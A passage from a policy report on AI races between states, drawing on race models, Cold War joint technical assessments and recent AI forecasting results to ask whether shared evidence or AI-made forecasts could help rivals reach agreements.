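Enforcement is even weaker. A company that made the promise on its own can change it without anyone else's agreement, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. A state that broke a treaty would at least risk that its rival would stop holding back too, unless it was already so far ahead that this didn't matter to it.

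### Does knowing more make a race more dangerous?

Ignorance may make rivals more careful even if they never reach an agreement. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

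A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If µ is large, ability matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, the model's formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
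| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 19% | 23% |

The race is safest when teams do not know even their own capability. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the real state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but largely shared the same uncertainty about how hard AI would be to build.

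When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks to catch up. When they also know each other's, the danger comes from close races, in which the leader cuts safety to stay ahead. If two rivals who knew only their own capability honestly exchanged files, the risk would rise in two rows of the table, fall in one and stay the same in the other. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information generally increases the danger, but acknowledge an exception when enmity and µ are both low.

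Their result depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop it and let luck play a part. They model two states, and if k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

eᵐᵏ¹ ÷ (eᵐᵏ¹ + eᵐᵏ²).

Here e is the constant 2.718…, k1 and k2 are the two states' scores, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a state has a 60% chance of winning if m is 2, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

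With this change, revealing both states' capabilities usually makes the race safer than letting each know only its own. A state that discovers it is far behind has less reason to cut corners. The danger from close competition outweighs this benefit only in very decisive races. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the balance changes when m is about 6. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

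Shared uncertainty about the research itself can keep m low, because a state that cannot tell which efforts will pay off gains little by sacrificing safety. Emery-Xu and his co-authors see this in the early history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. As the estimates narrowed, the American government spent far more and took greater risks. The war also gave it reasons for haste and secrecy, so the case does not isolate the effect of better forecasts.

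They also argue that honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the missile race of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force greatly overestimated the Soviet arsenal. But most of the American build-up came after the United States had corrected that mistake. By 1961 it knew that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union only 4, yet by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

Both models leave out agreements. Emery-Xu and his co-authors also assume that the two states know how decisive the race is, which is one of the main things nobody knows about AI. Armstrong and his co-authors add that secrecy can prevent rivals from building the trust an agreement needs.

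Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* models an agreement in which the trailing state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side can have reason to keep the agreement without outside enforcement. But when the rewards of being first are high, the agreement works only for some sizes of the gap between the two states. Negotiators would therefore need to know roughly how far ahead the leader was, and that knowledge could make the leader unwilling to accept the kind of equal terms that Bostrom hoped to secure early.

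## Joint technical assessments between rival states

Rival governments sometimes ask scientists from both sides to study a question that is blocking an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union did this several times over nuclear weapons, and a larger group of countries relied on a shared study when they negotiated over mining the ocean floor. In most of these cases the governments already wanted a deal before the experts agreed on anything.

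### Could anyone catch a secret nuclear test?

In the spring of 1958, the United States and the Soviet Union were considering an end to nuclear tests, but neither knew whether it could catch the other cheating. Aircraft can collect the radioactive debris from an explosion in the air, but an explosion deep underground may leave only a tremor, and earthquakes produce thousands of those every year. The main evidence on underground tests came from Rainier, a single American explosion in Nevada in 1957 with the force of 1,700 tons of TNT.

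Scientists met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August to work out what a monitoring network could detect. Eight countries took part, but Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes the meeting as effectively between the Soviet Union and the West. The Americans, British, French and Canadians formed a single team.

The Americans first proposed about 650 monitoring posts, and the Soviet side wanted 100 to 110. Both sides accepted a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and about 10 ships. The experts expected this network to identify about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. That would leave 20 to 100 such events a year that might have been explosions, and inspectors would have to visit the sites to find out.

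The day after the conference ended, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests while the two sides negotiated a treaty. Talks began on 31 October, and both countries soon stopped testing. The experts' conclusions gave Eisenhower an answer to officials who said nobody could police a ban, but interest in a ban predated the conference. Moscow had announced a halt to its own tests in March. American officials had already commissioned a study, reproduced in the State Department's *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, of whether a halt was technically feasible. Eisenhower's science advisers had also told him that an early halt would preserve an American technical lead.

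### The data that undid the estimate

In October 1958, just before the halt in testing, the United States carried out more underground tests in a series called Hardtack II. Their tremors were weaker than the experts had expected based on the Rainier test. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, but this difference was harder to see in the new recordings. American scientists now thought the network would perform as promised only for explosions above about 20 kilotons, instead of 5.

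The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that James Fisk, who had led the Western scientists at Geneva, told senior officials he considered the new data much more reliable than the Rainier data. British and American scientists reviewed the new data together and accepted a single revised table of what the network could detect, according to the State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group*. The British prime minister told Parliament in January 1959 that the two governments had also given the information to the Soviet delegation and suggested that experts study it (Hansard, 1959).

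This was close to an exchange of files on the disputed question, but it did not produce agreement. The new estimate favoured the West's demands. If the network could identify fewer earthquakes, the West would want more inspections on Soviet soil, and Moscow regarded inspections as a cover for spying.

The number of doubtful events mattered so much because each additional one made a fixed number of inspections less likely to find a secret test. If a treaty allows 20 inspections a year and a secret test is hidden among 100 unidentified tremors, inspectors who choose at random have a 20% chance of visiting the right place. With 1,000 tremors, the chance falls to 2%, and the treaty would have to allow 200 inspections to restore it. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a secret project that costs 0.1 and would gain 0.12 is worth attempting at a 2% chance of detection but not at 20%.

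Soviet officials also had some reason to suspect American motives, because the data could suit the United States even if they were sound. At the meeting where Fisk explained the data, an official argued that if the negotiations were going to collapse, it would look better for the United States for that to happen over controls than over the link between a test ban and wider disarmament.

American scientists criticised the network but also tried to repair it. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* describes a meeting in January 1959 on how to improve it without adding manned posts. But the physicist Albert Latter then calculated that a state could muffle an explosion by a factor of as much as 300 if it set the bomb off in a huge underground cavity. Hans Bethe, who presented this theory to the Soviet scientists, later wrote that he was embarrassed to do so, because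 it implied that Americans expected the Russians to cheat on a massive scale.

Two technical meetings in 1959 had different results. In June and July, Soviet and Western scientists agreed on how satellites and ground instruments could detect nuclear tests in space. A second meeting, on underground tests, began in late November. According to the *Report of the Delegation of the United States* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1960), the scientists had to consider which instrument readings should make an unidentified tremor suspicious enough to inspect. They agreed on some improvements to the instruments, but not on what the Hardtack data meant or on the rules for inspection. The meeting ended in December with separate statements, and Eisenhower blamed "politically guided" Soviet experts.

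The scientists who discussed detecting explosions in space had no better evidence than those who discussed detecting them from tremors. Their task was politically easier, though, because satellites can monitor for explosions without foreign inspectors entering any country's territory.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Uncertainty about detection helps explain why they exempted underground tests, but so do the weapons laboratories' wish to keep testing and the dispute over inspectors. Public fear of fallout and the shock of the Cuban missile crisis help explain why they signed a treaty at all.

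Much of the evidence that a complete ban was workable came from more than 1,500 underground explosions over the following 30 years, which such a ban would have stopped. These tests showed that seismologists could monitor a ban far better than the early negotiators had thought. By the late 1960s, seismologists had reached the standard that negotiators had wanted in 1963.

### Missile defence and the ABM Treaty

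The United States and the Soviet Union both began building systems to shoot down incoming missiles in the 1960s. Nobody knew how well these would work in a real attack, or how the other side would respond. Many American scientists thought that even a fairly good defence would be self-defeating, because the rival would add enough missiles to get through it, leaving both countries poorer and no safer.

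They put this argument to Soviet colleagues at private meetings, including the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both blocs. Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented it at a conference in India in 1964, but the Soviet participants were sceptical. Three years later the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who replied that defence was moral and attack immoral. Yet formal talks began in 1969, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited each country to two sites with 100 interceptors at each.

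The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in 1992 that an American community of arms-control specialists made the treaty possible. Its members developed the theory, helped prepare negotiating positions, proposed ways to verify compliance and passed their ideas to the Soviet Union. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), pays more attention to the Soviet side. He argues that scientists who could reach the top leaders had great influence in such a centralised state, but only if the leaders were willing to listen.

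Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to change their minds. The missile defence system they were building around Moscow had serious technical problems. In August 1969 the US Senate narrowly approved an American system, which threatened the Soviet Union with an expensive contest against a richer rival. New American missiles with several warheads each would have made any defence easier to overwhelm. The Soviet government could have reached McNamara's conclusion from its own engineers' results without hearing his argument.

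Each side could fire an interceptor at a practice warhead, but neither could test a whole system against hundreds of real ones. They could still sign the treaty without agreeing on exactly how well defences worked, because they had to agree only that an unlimited contest would be a waste.

The commitment problem under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was eased by the fact that a nationwide missile defence needed large radars, which took years to build and which satellites could photograph. American intelligence spotted a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989. But the treaty could not last through a lasting change in power and interests. Either side could leave with six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2002, when it was much stronger than Russia and wanted defences against other countries.

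### The disputed influence of nuclear winter

In 1983 five American scientists, including Carl Sagan, calculated that after a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to bring freezing temperatures to much of the northern hemisphere. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov obtained a similar result in Moscow with a more detailed climate model. In 1985 an international study with scientists from both blocs warned that famine could kill more people than the explosions. In 1986 the American climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider found that the cooling would probably be much milder than Sagan's group had estimated.

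The early agreement between American and Soviet results on nuclear winter was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the Soviet team took its estimates of fire and smoke largely from American work. Two models that start from the same uncertain number can produce similar results and both be wrong. Nobody could test the models against an actual nuclear war, and smaller fires were only a partial substitute.

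Mikhail Gorbachev later said that the work of Russian and American scientists on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. But he also faced a failing economy, an expensive arms race and, after 1986, the aftermath of Chernobyl, so he may have praised the research because it supported disarmament he already wanted. American intelligence analysts at the time thought that Moscow was using the theory mainly as propaganda.

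Bargaining theory gives another reason to expect a modest effect. In the earlier example of a nuclear war that does each side damage worth 0.9 of the prize, both would already rather give up the whole prize than fight. Raising the damage to twice the value of the prize would not change their choice. Nuclear winter should matter more to a government that hopes to disarm its enemy in a surprise attack, because smoke from the enemy's cities could harm the attacker even if the enemy fired no missiles back.

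### The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment

A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it by the mid-1980s, and the Reagan administration accused Moscow of exceeding the limit. Both countries could measure the tremors from Soviet tests, but they disagreed about how to calculate the yield, or explosive force, from them. Seismic waves lose less strength in the old, hard rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than in the rock under Nevada, so an analyst who used the Nevada formula would overestimate the yield of a Soviet test.

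The Soviet government knew the yields of its own tests, so the uncertainty was only partly shared, but the US government would not take its word. In 1988 each country let the other measure one of its explosions at close range, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. The Americans favoured using a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and its speed indicates the yield. Each side could then compare this direct measurement with the tremor and correct its formula for estimating yields from tremors.

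The governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. The experiment left American sceptics with fewer objections. But the two governments had designed it as part of negotiations already under way, and Gorbachev had accepted on-site inspection in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The general improvement in relations could explain much of the success. Both sides also had little to gain from cheating, since one test somewhat above 150 kilotons would not have changed the balance of power.

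### Dividing the profits of an industry that did not exist

The Law of the Sea talks, which lasted from 1973 to 1982, are the closest parallel to an argument over the future returns to AI. Delegates had to decide how much companies would pay an international authority to mine nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese from lumps of rock on the deep ocean floor, which no company had yet done commercially. Developing countries expected large profits and wanted large payments, while the United States and other industrial countries expected much smaller profits.

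In 1978, a team led by J. D. Nyhart at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a computer model of a mining project. Users could change the price of metals, the cost of equipment or the payments to the authority and see the effect on the company's rate of return. Delegates from both camps questioned the team at informal seminars.

Roger Fisher and William Ury describe one result in their negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*. India, speaking for developing countries, had proposed an initial fee of $60 million per site, and the United States wanted no fee. The model showed that companies would have to pay this fee about five years before a mine earned any money. For a company that requires an annual return of 18%, paying $60 million five years early is equivalent to paying about $137 million when revenue starts. The Indian delegate agreed to reconsider. The Americans, who had relied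 mostly on figures from mining companies, learned from the same model that companies could afford some fee.

James Sebenius, a member of the American delegation, called the model a mediator. It came from outside the negotiations, and its results were unwelcome to both sides in different ways. It also let delegates change position without appearing to give in to an opponent. The skill of Tommy Koh, the Singaporean diplomat who chaired the financial talks, probably mattered as well, as did the chance to trade concessions on other issues.

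The delegates did not have to agree on a single forecast of profits. The final text of 1982 let a company pay either a share of its output's value, which rose from 5% to 12% after ten years, or a smaller charge plus 35% to 70% of its profits, with the percentage rising with its actual rate of return. This contingent agreement suited both the delegates who expected large profits and those who expected small ones.

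The Reagan administration refused to sign the treaty anyway, citing its rules on technology transfer, its production limits and the authority's voting system. A 1994 agreement set aside the treaty's detailed financial terms. More than 40 years after the first model, no commercial deep-sea mining had begun. The MIT Materials Systems Laboratory's *Development of an Economic Model* (2022), prepared for the same authority, examined the still unsettled question of how different payment systems would affect the authority and the companies.

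### Did agreement on the facts come first?

| Case | Which came first? | Could the two sides test the answer? | Why might a side still break or refuse a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting nuclear tests, 1958–59 | Interest in a halt | Partly, with more explosions and better instruments | It might hide small tests |
| Missile defence, 1964–72 | Informal discussion of the theory, well before Soviet interest in a treaty | Only one part at a time | It might build a defence later |
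| Nuclear winter, 1983–86 | Research, with no particular deal in view | Not without a war | The research removed no existing reason |
| Measuring yields, 1988 | Negotiations | Yes, by direct measurement | It had little to gain by cheating |
| Seabed mining, 1978–82 | Negotiations | No, because no mine existed | It could stay outside the treaty |

Missile defence is the best candidate for a case in which experts created political interest, but the Soviet government also had its own evidence. Governments choose when to send their scientists, and they are more likely to set up a joint study when they already want an agreement, so a successful study may contribute little to the treaty that follows it. A successful study may also be followed by years without a treaty, as happened after the 1959 agreement on detecting nuclear tests in space.

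Testing helped in 1988, when each side could measure the quantity in dispute. In 1958, new tests did harm by overturning an estimate on which the governments had begun to build a treaty. The seabed negotiators avoided this danger by letting payments vary with profits.

The seabed case supports cautious hope about AI, but the resemblance is limited. A company that found an unusually rich site would have owed the authority more money, and it could not have used its profits to overpower the authority and cancel the debt. A state trailing in AI fears that a rival with a decisive lead could do the equivalent to it.

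### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to a standing scientific assessment of AI. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the more than 100 experts who work on it. An advisory panel comments on drafts. Its members are nominated by more than 30 countries, including China, and by the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. AI moved too fast for a yearly schedule, so the group published two shorter updates in between.

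The writers, not the governments, have the final say over the text, and they recommend no policies. Where experts differ, the writers describe the competing views and the missing evidence without having to agree on one answer, and they give a range of paths to 2030 instead of a single forecast. The Geneva experts of 1958 had a harder job because a treaty needed a definite number of monitoring posts.

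That freedom probably makes broad participation easier, but it also limits how much the assessment can help negotiators, because a government that expects slow progress and one that expects a takeoff can both find their forecast within the range. The assessment also relies mainly on published research, so it cannot settle questions whose answers are in company or government files. *Time* reported that the United States, one of the two leading rivals, declined to back the 2026 edition.

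### The US–China dialogue

Washington and Beijing have also talked directly, sending delegations to Switzerland in 2024 after a summit in California in 2023. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that, according to four people who attended, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally saw American proposals for limits as "a trap". Soviet officials had viewed inspections similarly. In November 2024, the two governments still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, a promise that did not depend on any forecast.

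They began to discuss an emergency channel again in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. In this case, evidence about the technology does seem to have come before political interest. But the evidence was a working product, and neither government needed a joint study to be alarmed by it.

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first exchange in September, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It took place during trade consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes it as candid and constructive. Days later, the two presidents agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements.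 The two texts are almost identical, but the Americans write "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI". The governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits but do not commit to assessing anything together.

The channel is meant for a different kind of uncertainty, in which one government knows something the other does not. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would want to know whether Washington had ordered it. American officials would usually know the answer, but would have difficulty getting Beijing to believe them. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

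The two sides would also have to decide what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each country would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then need a common threshold for notifying each other. Without the domestic rules, a government might learn about an accident no sooner than its rival.

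At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination to keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither government has explained how it would work. Satellite photographs, which inspectors could use to count missile sites in 1972, cannot show whether a person or a program chose a target.

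The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected could become something like the 1988 experiment if the two countries tested the same models, each using its own methods, and then worked out why their results differed. They would learn how to interpret each other's scores, which would help with any later treaty that used a score as a trigger, but they would still not know how much the next generation of models will improve.

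Both governments are still acting on their own forecasts. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The day after the meeting, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Trump said that the two countries could develop safeguards together, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins". Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He believes the United States is ahead, but China is near enough to think it can catch up.

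## Common forecasts made with AI

Joint studies by rival scientists have taken weeks or months, and some have ended with the scientists issuing separate statements. AI systems now forecast many events about as well as the best human forecasters, and one company's system takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars per question. If two governments both accepted such a system's forecasts, they could bargain using the same probabilities.

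### How well AI systems forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions ask how published figures, such as share prices, will change. Market questions come from prediction sites and often concern one-off events. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI had done before.

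ForecastBench scores a forecast by squaring the difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. ForecastBench then adjusts for difficulty and converts the results to a scale where 100 is perfect and answering 50% every time scores about 50. In August, Cassi's system scored 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6.

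The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026). Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* to comparing improving AI systems with two-year-old forecasts by people.

ForecastBench also gives forecasters a recent market price for each market question, and anyone who submitted that price as their forecast would score about 71. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price. None demonstrably beat it, after allowing for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is barely better than answering 50% every time. Two governments arguing about takeoff would have no well-informed price to give their AI system.

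On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, though the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes questions about the price of oil, a hantavirus outbreak and limits on data centres. Entrants earned the most points by being closest to the right answer for longest. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours on his system.

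Metaculus runs a stricter comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points per question. By spring 2026, their lead had shrunk to 1.25 points over 99 questions, according to Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead was 0.26 points in the summer, far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system.

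### Why skill over months says little about takeoff

The cup covered four months, and the spring questions all resolved between January and May. One was about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. A forecaster can start from Tesla's past deliveries and adjust for recent news, but has no past cases to start from when forecasting a takeoff or the first use of a new weapon. The standard instructions for Metaculus's own AI systems recommend extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for the Tesla question, but in a dispute about takeoff, whether change will be slow is the very thing the parties disagree about.

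A treaty also raises conditional questions, such as how likely a catastrophe would be if both sides stopped training larger models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement. They are also testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which is impossible with a real war.

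Forecasters have been especially bad at predicting AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Some experts regard these failures as a single run of bad luck, since AI's abilities tend to improve together. Others suspect that past rates of change are a poor starting point for forecasting AI. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress does not help much, because the forecaster raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what fast progress would imply.

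Even a good short-term record may not show whom to believe about the long term. Superforecasters and domain experts in the 2022 tournament did equally well overall on 38 near-term questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

### Kreps's proposal for shared simulation

In her chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps proposes that rivals use AGI to forecast the consequences of their actions in a crisis. Governments, companies or coalitions of the two would each build and control their own simulation platform, but would adopt common protocols for stress tests, input assumptions and the format of results. Participation would be voluntary. She considers a single AGI under United Nations control politically and technically implausible.

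AI platforms might estimate the economic damage from sanctions, the effects of a blockade on domestic politics, or the chance that a proxy conflict would spread. Kreps argues that even partial agreement about the likely consequences of particular moves could give diplomacy a shared basis. She thinks the uniformity that critics say AI brings to writing and art would be a virtue here.

The bargaining model supports her emphasis on partial agreement. In the earlier example, each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, and no deal was possible because A put its own chance of winning at 0.7 while B put A's chance at 0.4. If the simulations moved each estimate by only 0.05 towards the other, A would accept as little as 0.55 of the prize and B would concede up to 0.55, so a deal would be barely possible.

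The platforms depend on AGI, so they would come too late to make the ambiguous period before it safer, unless less capable systems could do some of the work. She also acknowledges that governments might treat a simulation's results as neutral truth when the simulation rests on bad assumptions. She adds that China might keep its crisis models secret to gain an advantage or to deceive its rivals.

### What both sides would have to accept

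Both governments would have to trust the information that goes into the forecast. Much of the best evidence about the pace of AI is in laboratories' private records, and a country that wanted to look strong could leave its failed training runs out of the files it supplied. Even if both countries supplied their files honestly, the forecast could reveal what was in them. In the earlier example with six possible situations, a single number was enough for B to learn what A knew. Similarly, a government that saw the joint forecast change whenever its rival added a file could infer something about what the file contained.

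The governments would also need a system that neither had trained to favor its side. They could run identical copies on their own computers and compare the results. But *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated runs of the same system produce different forecasts. Each run samples words at random and may retrieve different documents, and small variations in the computation generally cannot be switched off. The governments would therefore have to compare averages over many runs. Matching averages would indicate that both sides probably had the same system, but would not reveal a hidden bias, because both copies would share it.

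Defining the questions would take as much care as designing the forecasting system. Every Metaculus question has detailed rules for deciding the answer. A question about takeoff would have to specify which measure of AI must rise, by how much and over what period. Otherwise, two governments could accept the same forecast of 30% but take it to refer to different events.

Both sides would want a record of past forecasts that they could check. Developers can test a system on old events by giving it only information from before those events, but the system may have learned the results in training. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* finds that nobody has tested claims that AI matches superforecasters rigorously enough to rule out such leaks or statistical noise. Forecasts that both governments received before the events would make a more convincing record.

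The parties would also have to agree on how to score a common forecast. The superforecasters' published score for market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus traces the fall to a harder pool of questions, which changed the scale.

### When both systems make the same mistake

AI systems that learned from similar data may share errors, so if an American system and a Chinese one gave the same forecast, the two governments might put too much weight on the agreement. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 questions whose answers were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together exactly. All three were too inclined to predict that events would happen. By the usual formula, three forecasters with errors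 this similar are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones.

That figure probably overstates the problem. The outcome of the question is part of every error, so two forecasters who answered 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. Spiro also used older models. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) provides more direct evidence that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong. More accurate models do this more often, so better systems might not solve the problem.

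Forecasts from AI systems built in different countries are not necessarily independent either. Aitchison and colleagues compared forecasts on 113 questions and found that China's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 made predictions close to those of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Predictions from Grok 4, built by the American company xAI, differed more. Similar predictions can all be correct, but their similarity is weak evidence that each system provides an independent check on the others.

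Suppose two AI systems are each right 80% of the time about whether takeoff will be fast, and a government starts with even odds. If both predict a slow takeoff and their errors are independent, the government should be 94% confident that takeoff will be slow. If they always make the same errors, it should be only 80% confident, the same as with one prediction.

Governments that both believed a false forecast could still divide the prize peacefully, at least until they discovered the truth, because the bargaining range depends on whether the two sides agree. The greater danger is that they would agree to ignore a real risk. Suppose a race has a 15% chance of destroying the prize and no other downside, while inspections under a treaty would use up 6% of the prize in total, so the treaty is worth having. If both governments' AI systems estimate the risk at 2%, racing seems to waste less than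 inspections would, and both governments race. Forecasters have often underestimated AI, so this kind of error is a serious possibility.

### Choosing, ignoring and reacting to forecasts

With many systems available, each government could pick the one that suited it. Suppose several respected systems put A's chance of winning between 0.45 and 0.75. A would cite 0.75 and B would cite 0.45, and with losses of 0.1 each they could not settle. Past scores might not show which system was better, since the leading ones in the spring tournament were too close to separate. The two sides could avoid this problem by agreeing on a system, or a rule for combining several, before any system answered the disputed question. Adding more systems would not by itself solve the problem. In the summer tournament, the ten best systems combined did far better than all 274 combined.

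A government might also keep a better forecaster to itself. *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government. A founder of another company, Preseen, told the newspaper he was a little scared that Russia or China might have better systems.

Such a system could let one side privately learn something that neither side knew before. In the earlier example where A had private measurements of its strength, B would risk a war if those measurements were right more than 75% of the time. An equally accurate joint forecast would not cause a war in that example, because B would know what to offer.

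Officials may ignore even a forecast they have no reason to distrust. In 1990 American intelligence agencies predicted that Yugoslavia would cease to function as a federal state within a year and probably break up within two. The prediction was right but had little effect on American policy. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, suggests that working out how to use forecasts may now be harder than making accurate ones. AI systems can set out their reasoning at length and test alternative assumptions, which may help to persuade an official, but they cannot make an unwelcome answer politically useful.

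When officials do act on a forecast, they may make it false. Suppose an attack has a 60% chance of happening if the target takes no precautions and a 10% chance if it does, and the target takes precautions whenever the public forecast is 30% or more. No public forecast can then be right, because any forecast of 30% or more brings the true chance down to 10%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 60%.

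This problem disappears if the target responds gradually. If the chance of attack starts at 60% and falls by half a point for each percentage point in the forecast, a forecast of 40% is right, because it lowers the chance by 20 points. Forecasters could instead publish the chance of an attack if nobody takes precautions. But once the target has taken them, nobody can check that number, and a successful warning may look like a false alarm.

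### If the forecast were perfect

If all these problems were solved, both governments would receive and believe the best possible odds on how AI will develop, whether a lead will be decisive, and who would win a conflict at any date. The table applies such a forecast to the report's earlier examples.

| Obstacle | Without the forecast | With the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Different beliefs about the odds | A wants 0.6 of the prize and B concedes 0.5 | If the true odds are 0.55, any share for A between 0.45 and 0.65 works |
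| Optimism about unknown odds | A wants 0.6 and B concedes 0.4 | If the true odds are even, any share between 0.4 and 0.6 works |
| A taste for gambling at even odds | A wants 0.63 and B concedes 0.60 | No change |
| A prize that only one side can hold | The loser of a lottery would rather fight | No change |
| A certain fall in A's power | A expects 1.1 from war and at most 1 from peace | No change |

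If governments relied on a common forecast made with AI, they would no longer disagree about the odds or be able to bluff about anything the forecast covered. They could still bluff about how much loss they would accept.

A common forecast would also remove ambiguity, because the odds would be known. A taste for gambling would remain a possible cause of failure as long as the outcome depended on chance. If the forecast gave the result of a race with certainty, A would have nothing to gamble on and would settle for slightly less than that result. But forecasts may never get close to certainty. Weather forecasts become random after about 15 days because of chaos in the atmosphere, according to Hindustan Times, and political forecasts may have similar limits.

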